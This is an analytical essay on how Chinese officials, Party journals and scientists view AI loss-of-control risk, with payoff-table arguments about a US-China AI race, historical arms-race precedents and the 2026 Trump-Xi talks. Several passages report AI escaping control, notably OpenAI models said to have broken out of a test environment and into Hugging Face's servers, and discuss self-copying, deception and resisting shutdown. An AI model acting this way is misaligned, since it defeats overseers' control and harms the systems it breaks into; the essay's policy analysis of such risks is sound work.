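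Xi gave the opening speech at the 2026 conference himself, which DigiChina takes as further evidence of how much the government cares about the issue. In a passage that Zhang Hongshi (2026) quotes in the *People's Daily*, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would "always" be under human control. The passage has more authority than any adviser's warning because it comes from Xi. But he also spoke about preventing misuse in the same passage, and he didn't explain there how people might lose control.

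Xi also said that AI was like a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained the remark and listed the risks as biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data. The commentator added that stability without speed is stagnation.

Premier Li used stronger words at the "Summer Davos" meeting, where he said the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulated them too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. The phrase alone doesn't show that Li had runaway AI in mind, because a government can lose control of a technology the way it loses control of a housing market, without any machine disobeying its makers.

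The AI Safety Governance Framework, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, is much more explicit. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, includes the risk that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A year later, version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its basic principles. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The first two versions are non-binding guidance for companies and the writers of technical standards. Chinese specialists had therefore described this danger in an official document two years before *Qiushi* warned about human survival.

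### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

Qing Yuan published an article on 16 November 2026 whose title translates as *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In a paragraph about risks that cross borders, Qing lists forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The paragraph ends with a single sentence warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

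In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, faster and faster. Some Chinese readers take the article's phrase, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rest of the article supports the stronger meaning. Qing describes AI as a technology that can improve itself and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

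Observers disagree about how much authority the warning has. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Table.Media's *National security* (2026), which is about a different *Qiushi* article, explains that people generally treat the journal's articles as political guidelines for the Party. Others read the warning as the journal's own view, not as an announcement of a change in policy.

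The second reading fits the details better. The article gives no job title or institution for Qing, whereas Yu Xiaohui signed his May article on AI in *Qiushi* as president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. According to its title, Yu's article was about the "competitive landscape", and he wrote that Xi regards faster development of AI as a strategic question for China. Anyone who treated every *Qiushi* article as a guideline would have to take Yu's as seriously as Qing's.

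Xi's own words in the November article are also milder than Qing's. Qing's recommendations on monitoring, emergency response and human control repeat Xi's July speech almost word for word, but none of the passages Qing quotes from Xi mentions an intelligence explosion or human survival. The Party's willingness to print this warning in its main theoretical journal is new and important, but it doesn't show that the Politburo believes the warning.

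Qing does not call for slowing down either. The article recommends red lines, without listing any, and reasonable room for industry to experiment. It opposes export controls. Qing writes that countries should begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This may be realistic diplomacy, since Qing thinks distrust has already held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. But it is a slow way to prepare for an intelligence explosion, which could be over before the two countries moved on to more sensitive subjects.

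The warning is also ambiguous evidence about a race, because if Chinese leaders came to share Qing's belief that an intelligence explosion is possible, they might become more cautious or decide to race. A government that thinks such an explosion could kill everyone has reason to be careful. But many Americans want to race because they think it would give a decisive advantage to the first country to get there. So the article gives some hope of caution, and it also slightly weakens the claim that nobody near the leadership takes such ideas seriously.

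Other Party writers had discussed loss of control earlier in 2026. After two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that something people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong explained the danger with Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and that uses up more and more of the earth to do so. Such a system removes whatever stands between it and its goal, even though it has no malice.

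Zhong concluded that the risk is real but that refusing to develop AI would be the wrong response. Zhong blamed the incident partly on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation. These criticisms make China's approach look like a sensible middle course, so a Party writer can take loss of control seriously and still use it to promote Chinese policy.

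In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) took the opposite view in *Red Flag Manuscript*, another Party theory journal. Yang thinks AI is a tool that extends human abilities, without consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own, and that treating it as another kind of mind could lead China into strategic mistakes. He warns against both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms. But AI could be dangerous even without consciousness, as Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker would be. Yang's article shows that the Party's theory journals had no single position on the question in 2026.

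### Whose control?

China's top intelligence official, the minister of state security Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten" China's political, institutional and ideological security. His article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that his main fear is "hostile forces" using deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society. He also warned that AI makes it easier to find and exploit software flaws. He did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down.

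Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes the article as the most detailed and senior account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. Kyle Chan says in the Infobae piece that officials worry about, for example, a fake video in which Xi appears to announce something he never said. Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to cybersecurity.

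Chen warns about people who use AI against the Party, whereas Qing warns about the AI itself. The difference is easy to miss in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for *anquan* may want AI that obeys its makers, AI that foreigners can't sabotage, or AI that never criticises the Party. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, sees preserving Party control as inseparable from China's AI race.

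Content controls require developers to test whether a model will say something forbidden. A rule against loss of control would require them to test whether the model copies itself, deceives its supervisors or resists being shut down. Content tests don't cover these behaviors, so a chatbot that never discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests could still break out of its test environment.

Some measures would serve both purposes. Zhong wants clear limits on what an AI agent may decide and records of what it has done. Zhang Hongshi wants special monitoring for high-risk systems, with logs that auditors can check and people ready to take over. Because the Party values control so highly, it might also come to fear AI that obeys nobody, including the Party. But years of filtering speech would teach regulators little about how to prevent such AI.

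### What the scientists have signed

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have signed much stronger warnings than any official has. Two of the statements in the table came from American non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The others came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The third column lists only some of the Chinese signatories.

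| Date | Statement | Chinese signatories include | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2023 | International Dialogues, Ditchley Park, England | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
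| March 2024 | International Dialogues, Beijing | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang | Red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| September 2024 | International Dialogues, Venice | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Agreements between countries on preparing for AI emergencies; research on verification |
| July 2025 | International Dialogues, Shanghai | Andrew Yao | Proof of safety from developers before release; red lines that others can verify |
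| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

The requests became more demanding over time. Several heads of American laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building larger models, which the statement allowed. A ban on superintelligence would stop a race to build it, and the red line against self-improvement would affect Chinese companies now. Zhipu plans a "fully self-training system", which could cross that line, depending on how much its engineers would have to approve.

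Andrew Yao has the most prestige of the group. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has trained many leading Chinese AI researchers at Tsinghua University. In 2024 Xi praised his work there in a published letter. The letter shows that China's leaders value him as a scientist and teacher, but not that they consult him about extinction risk. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before he founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, so he probably has more influence on companies than on the Politburo.

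Zeng Yi, who also works on brain-inspired AI, has argued his case in state media. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) prints excerpts from an interview he gave to a *People's Daily* commentator after the call for a ban. Zeng describes AGI as a tool close to human intelligence, but superintelligence as something like a living being whose thoughts people might not understand. He says the result could be catastrophic if its goals differed even slightly from human values. He wants an international institution to govern AI, opposes an "arms race", and concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to rush into something irreversible. The newspaper notes that these views are not necessarily its own.

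By November 2026 Zeng was making a different argument. In an interview at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, published by Guangming Online, he said that stronger safety measures were not meant to limit development, and that research had shown a model could be made very safe with no real loss of ability. If that were true in general, nobody would have to choose between speed and safety. But results from today's models are weak evidence about superintelligence, and Zeng had said in February that the current method of teaching AI human values, in which people rate its answers, would probably fail for such systems. He may have changed his mind, or he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade officials who want growth.

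Zeng is well placed to persuade them. He chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a state-backed organisation, and in the interview he proposed that the government warn companies about safety hazards and that countries tell one another about serious incidents. These requests are modest compared with a ban. Advisers who want to keep their access may have to ask for things the government could easily accept.

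Zhang Hongjiang, an investor who helped start one of Beijing's leading AI institutes, made a more demanding request in September. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quotes him as saying that developers should put more energy and resources into testing models' reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities". Scholars have also taken up the subject in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report on superintelligence by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), whose contributors include people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state standards institute. Concern about superintelligence has therefore spread beyond the few scientists who sign international letters, though there is no good measure of how far.

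### The case against slowing down

Gao Wen's access to the leadership is better documented than that of most of the signatories. He lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018 and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

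Gao was responding to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, but his views are closer to theirs than the headlines suggest. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to produce such systems. Gao and Amodei disagree about whether to slow AI in general, but much less about whether to restrict some kinds of AI.

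Gao's approach works only if someone can recognise a dangerous system in time. According to Free Press Journal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that even developers may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. If Xue is right, regulators who waited for clear signs of trouble would sometimes act too late. This is the best reason for slowing down before anyone has identified a dangerous model, and Gao doesn't address it in the reported remarks.

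Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation, and said companies should have to report accidents. The comparison supports more regulation than he seems to want, because aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground the whole fleet after a crash, regardless of market forces. In October, Gong had told Caixin that failing to develop AI was the greatest danger of all, and that demands for absolute safety should not stop progress.

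Some Chinese officials go further and suspect that American warnings are meant to hold China back. According to Chiang Rai Times' *China's Spy Chief*, when Amodei wrote about the dangers of a Chinese lead, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that containing China's technology sector served nobody's interests. The same article says Beijing dismissed the American concerns as fearmongering. In his article, Chen similarly expects countries that are ahead in AI to cite national security as a reason to control technology and monopolise technical standards.

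The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei argues in the same essay for slowing down and for denying China advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he wants China to slow down more than the United States. But a warning can serve American interests and still be correct. Zhong, a critic of American policy, accepted OpenAI's account of what its models did to Hugging Face and used it as evidence that loss of control is a real risk.

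Infobae quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, as saying that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and not as a shared humanitarian mission. That seems true of Chen, but less clearly true of the scientists, who have signed the same texts as their Western colleagues, or of Xue and Gong, who told the Hong Kong forum that they saw room for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

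### What the precautions cost

Beijing has given up almost nothing by making statements about human control. The 2023 initiative wins it goodwill in developing countries and helps it criticise export controls. A government would make such statements whether it feared loss of control or only wanted to look responsible, so they are weak evidence of what it fears. Rules that delay products or make companies pay for tests are better evidence, because a government that cared only about speed would avoid them.

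China does have such rules for content, as Baidu's long wait to release its chatbot showed. Since 2024, a technical standard for generative AI, now a national one, has listed 31 risks for developers to check, from violating "core socialist values" to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The list doesn't include the risk that a model will escape from its developers. Companies have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They also have to show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable and that it refuses questions it shouldn't answer.

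Whatever their purpose, these rules slow companies down, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing would sacrifice everything for speed. But officials softened their draft rules in 2023 when ChatGPT made them feel behind. They could also soften any rule on loss of control if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to build AGI.

China has mostly guidance and proposals on loss of control. It still has no comprehensive AI law, although the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, Free Press Journal reports. A *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi, who runs a provincial academy of social sciences, gives an idea of what the law might contain. He wants high-risk uses of AI to go through safety assessment, testing and continuous monitoring, with legal controls on who may enter the market, and lighter rules for everything else. But the article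 is not a draft of the law, and Zhang works outside the ministries that will write it.

Chinese companies have also made promises about safety. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework with red lines for dangers that include loss of control.

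All these promises are voluntary, and a company can keep most of them by hiring a small team and publishing a report. Zhipu's Seoul promise is the exception, because keeping it could mean giving up a model. Zhipu's self-training system would be a good test of that promise. The promise would start to constrain Zhipu if the company published the level of risk at which it would stop and let outsiders check its measurements.

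American companies have given up more for safety than Chinese ones. Amodei and Altman both say they slowed internal development in 2026, and Altman says this put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had little choice after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and some of its critics would say it should have stopped earlier. Chinese laboratories may not yet have built a model that frightens them as much, since even Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

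This excuse will weaken as Chinese models improve. If a Chinese model reaches the abilities that led OpenAI to stop training, Moonshot or DeepSeek will have to decide whether to publish its weights, and the Chinese government will have to decide whether to let them. If either refused, the companies would lose users and the government would lose some of its standing as a champion of open AI. If officials blocked publication because they feared people could not control the model, that would be far better evidence of their views than the sentence in *Qiushi*.

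## Would China slow down if the United States did?

"Regardless of US restraint" is the hardest part of the race premise to test, because Chinese budgets, speeches and data centres show only what China does while the United States is still pushing ahead. If the United States slowed down, China's response would probably depend on what it could gain by continuing alone and how soon the United States would notice that it was doing so.

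### Two payoff tables

Suppose each country chooses between holding back and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the United States. The payoffs for China are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 2 |

By the earlier arithmetic, restraint is the better choice with these values if *q*, the chance that China holds back, is above two thirds. Below that, racing is better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together, though a hunter who turns up alone goes hungry. Evidence about China matters a great deal here because it can move *q* across the threshold and change which choice is better.

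Now change one number, so that racing alone is worth 5.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* for every possible *q*. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so evidence about Chinese intentions doesn't change the choice. People who rank the outcomes this way may cite Chinese ambitions as their reason for racing, but they would race even if China had no such ambitions.

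Both calculations assume that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. Suppose that China would certainly race if the United States raced, and would show restraint with probability *r* if the United States did. Racing is then worth 2 and restraint is worth 4*r*, so restraint is better in both tables if *r* is above one half.

In the first table, if China saw the United States holding back, it would do best to hold back too, since it would get 4 instead of 3. In the second, it would do better to race. So the prediction that China would race "regardless of US restraint" is natural under the second table but odd under the first, at least if the Chinese government sees the payoffs the same way.

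### Which table is right?

The second table applies if a small lead in AGI gives lasting dominance and the leader can keep its AI under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both conditions. They point out that a country with advanced AI might defeat one with today's AI but not one that is only slightly behind. If AI improves through 30 levels, for example, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would also have to stop its rival from stealing the model. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at about two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five can stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

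Racing alone is also worth less if it endangers the racer. Suppose it is worth 5 if it goes well and 0 if people lose control of the AI. A 10% chance of losing control reduces its value to 4.5, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A 40% chance reduces it to 3, as in the first table. Two people who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

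Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think racing makes AI harder to control. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails one. Supporters of racing answer that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, so slower progress would slow safety research too. This is a good argument about technical work, but it applies much less to laws, treaties and military precautions, which take time however good the models are.

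Restraint could also be better whatever China does. If a contest between two hurried projects would probably end in human extinction, it could be worse for Americans than a Chinese victory, and its value would fall from 2 to below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. Few governments would act on it, since it means letting a rival win.

### Testing the case against racing

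The paper builds its argument by revising a payoff table three times. The last column in the version below uses the same calculation as above, although the paper's numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When restraint is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
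| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never (equal if China is certain to hold back) |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If China is more than one-third likely to hold back |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice at the third step, which is true strictly speaking. But racing is still never worse than restraint at that step, and it is better if there is any chance that China races. With these payoffs, the dangers of a race and the doubts about domination therefore don't justify restraint. The case for restraint depends almost entirely on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

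That step depends on the two countries being able to cooperate. The paper suggests agreements on safety testing, joint research and perhaps a shared decision not to build AGI yet. Inspectors could check compliance by monitoring large computing clusters, and other countries could punish cheating with economic sanctions. But the paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and it doesn't estimate how likely an agreement is. It shows that restraint would be sensible if Washington and Beijing could verify it, which is a weaker claim than its conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest.

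Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. The idea comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who call it mutual assured AI malfunction. It could hold China back even if the governments don't trust each other. However, better cybersecurity might leave missiles as the only way to carry out the threat, and better algorithms might eventually make large data centres, the obvious targets, unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether anyone should try it.

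### Can talk of a race start one?

If the best response to a racing rival is to race too, a country can start a race by convincing its rival that it is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways this could happen. Chinese leaders might conclude that they must race to avoid domination, or they might wrongly decide that mutual restraint is impossible. Either belief would lower *q*, and Americans would then cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

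Rendall and colleagues, who share this fear, warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of AI. They argue that no such race has begun, since neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. The point about chip sales looked weaker a month later, when the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

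So far, American talk about AGI has had little visible effect on Beijing's plans for it. Two years after a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, China had announced nothing similar and was holding up American chips in Hong Kong. Chinese officials may have dismissed the talk as salesmanship or electioneering. American actions seem to have had more effect, since export controls spurred China to make its own chips. This suggests that a large, state-backed American AGI project would be much more likely than speeches to provoke a Chinese one.

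Even if American racing could start a Chinese race, the United States might not be able to stop it by slowing down, because Chinese companies and ministries that had received money for AGI would want to keep it. The argument about a self-fulfilling race is therefore a better reason to avoid starting a race than to expect that one side could end it alone.

Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely. A state that expected a rival to gain total dominance might attack first, but leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't go to war over it. If American officials convinced Beijing that the first country to build AGI would rule the world, they could make both a race and a war more likely.

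### What Beijing could gain from an American pause

The evidence that China isn't racing toward AGI comes from years in which it had little prospect of winning. A government that expects to come second may sensibly spend its money on factories and robots instead. If the United States stopped, China would have a realistic chance of winning, and its government might decide to race. So someone can accept nearly everything that sceptics of the race say about Chinese policy today and still expect Beijing to exploit a pause.

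They can add that China could monitor an American pause more easily than the United States could monitor a Chinese one. American companies would have to tell their investors about a pause, and journalists and Congress would notice if they broke it. China's leadership could keep calling for human control while DeepSeek and its rivals carried on, without ever deciding to break a pause. By the arithmetic set out earlier, if Chinese companies advanced as fast as American companies had before the pause, they would catch up in a time equal to their current lag.

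President Trump has made a simpler version of the argument. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, which is longer than most measurements suggest. He may be right about the motive, since the trailing country gains more from a freeze. But China may also be willing to stop if the United States does, and only an offer of mutual limits would show whether it is.

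The best answer to the fear of exploitation is that the United States could resume racing if China cheated. The payoff of 0 in the tables assumes that the United States holds back until China has won. If it noticed the cheating and resumed in time, its payoff for holding back alone might be 1 or 1.5. The required chance of Chinese restraint in the first table would then fall from two thirds to one half or one third, respectively. In the second table, racing would still be better for the United States if only this payoff changed. But a quick American restart would also keep China from racing alone for long, so China's payoff for cheating would fall below 5. If it fell below 4, China would do better to hold back.

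All this depends on early warning of a Chinese sprint. Beijing would probably have to release the chips in Hong Kong or build much larger clusters to sprint, and outsiders would have a good chance of detecting either. They would be much less likely to detect a better algorithm. An American pause is therefore safest while progress still requires very large numbers of chips, and it becomes riskier as researchers learn to do more with fewer.

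Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Their doubt about the first assumption is in tension with their own view that a war between two nuclear powers over AI is hard to imagine. Their stronger objection is that the plan relies on the US government to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in the subject.

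### Three precedents

In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt, and the United States eventually started the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it never paid for an industrial programme. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience once he learned there was no German bomb. Spies in the project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb by 1949.

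The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was wrong, but acting on it was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could check and a Nazi monopoly would have been a disaster. This supports Aschenbrenner's advice to plan for the worst. Later events support his critics, since the Manhattan Project continued after its original justification was gone and helped a different rival, the Soviet Union, build a bomb sooner.

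The missile gap is a clearer case of error. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built a huge force too, so the mistaken belief in a race helped to start one. Qian thinks Americans are making a similar error about China today by mistaking stated ambitions for achievements.

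The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best precedent for people who distrust Beijing. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for Moscow. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them, and the Soviet Union then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted to the programme in 1992.

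The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program for two decades despite American restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and factories that make vaccines or pesticides can hide work on weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly cheating too. Even an honest unilateral halt may not persuade a rival to stop if the rival doesn't believe it is real. The United States didn't suffer much for its restraint, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It might have no such protection against a rival with AGI, if AGI is as decisive as supporters of racing think.

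Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, and grid data can show how much power it uses, but neither can show whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training a more capable one. Three cases are too few to show how often rivals cheat, but they suggest that Washington would learn more about Chinese restraint from good inspections than from Beijing's statements.

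Rivals have also cooperated on safety without trusting each other. Rendall and colleagues cite the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so the United States could share ways of keeping AI under control even while competing. Sharing them would make sense in both payoff tables, because the benefit doesn't depend on China slowing down.

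### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September that the two countries had "just held their first AI dialogue", presumably the first of Trump's second term.

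Before his talks with Xi in Washington that week, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day.

The summit produced two agreements on AI. The countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News reports that China's statement confirmed both agreements. Neither government specified which incidents the channel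 would cover or what each would tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

The White House promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times took this to mean Trump's next meeting with Xi, while CBS News described a separate dialogue on AI. On the day Xi left, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American technology to China.

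The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the account by Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi says that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's proposal and does not say that Trump accepted it. In the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet released its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

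Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when they would take effect or how they would be enforced. He also told NBC that it would be good to have at least a minimum of guardrails but, when asked what that meant, said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, HuffPost's Greek edition reports. This was still a change, since he had ruled out guardrails in September, though Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that he opposed worldwide rules on the day he met Xi.

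The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he spoke only of "major" military operations, which is a narrower promise. He added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

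| Subject | Who has described it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Communication about AI incidents |
| Cooperation on AI | China's readout | Not specified |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Not specified |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | The military use of AI |

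None of these commitments covers frontier development. Neither country has promised to limit the size of training runs, restrict AI that improves itself, or hold back a dangerous model. The incident channel could help after an accident, and the military understanding, if Beijing confirms it, would restrict how armies use AI that already exists. The guardrails could in principle cover development, but only Trump has described them. Such announcements call for caution. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) notes that several informal deals between the two countries fell apart that year because they disagreed about what the terms were.

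The talks therefore provide almost no evidence about how China would respond to American restraint, because the United States has not offered any. China has neither refused a mutual slowdown nor proposed one that would bind its own laboratories. But it has heard the American president say that the United States will not slow down. If it believes him, it does better in both payoff tables by racing than by holding back alone.
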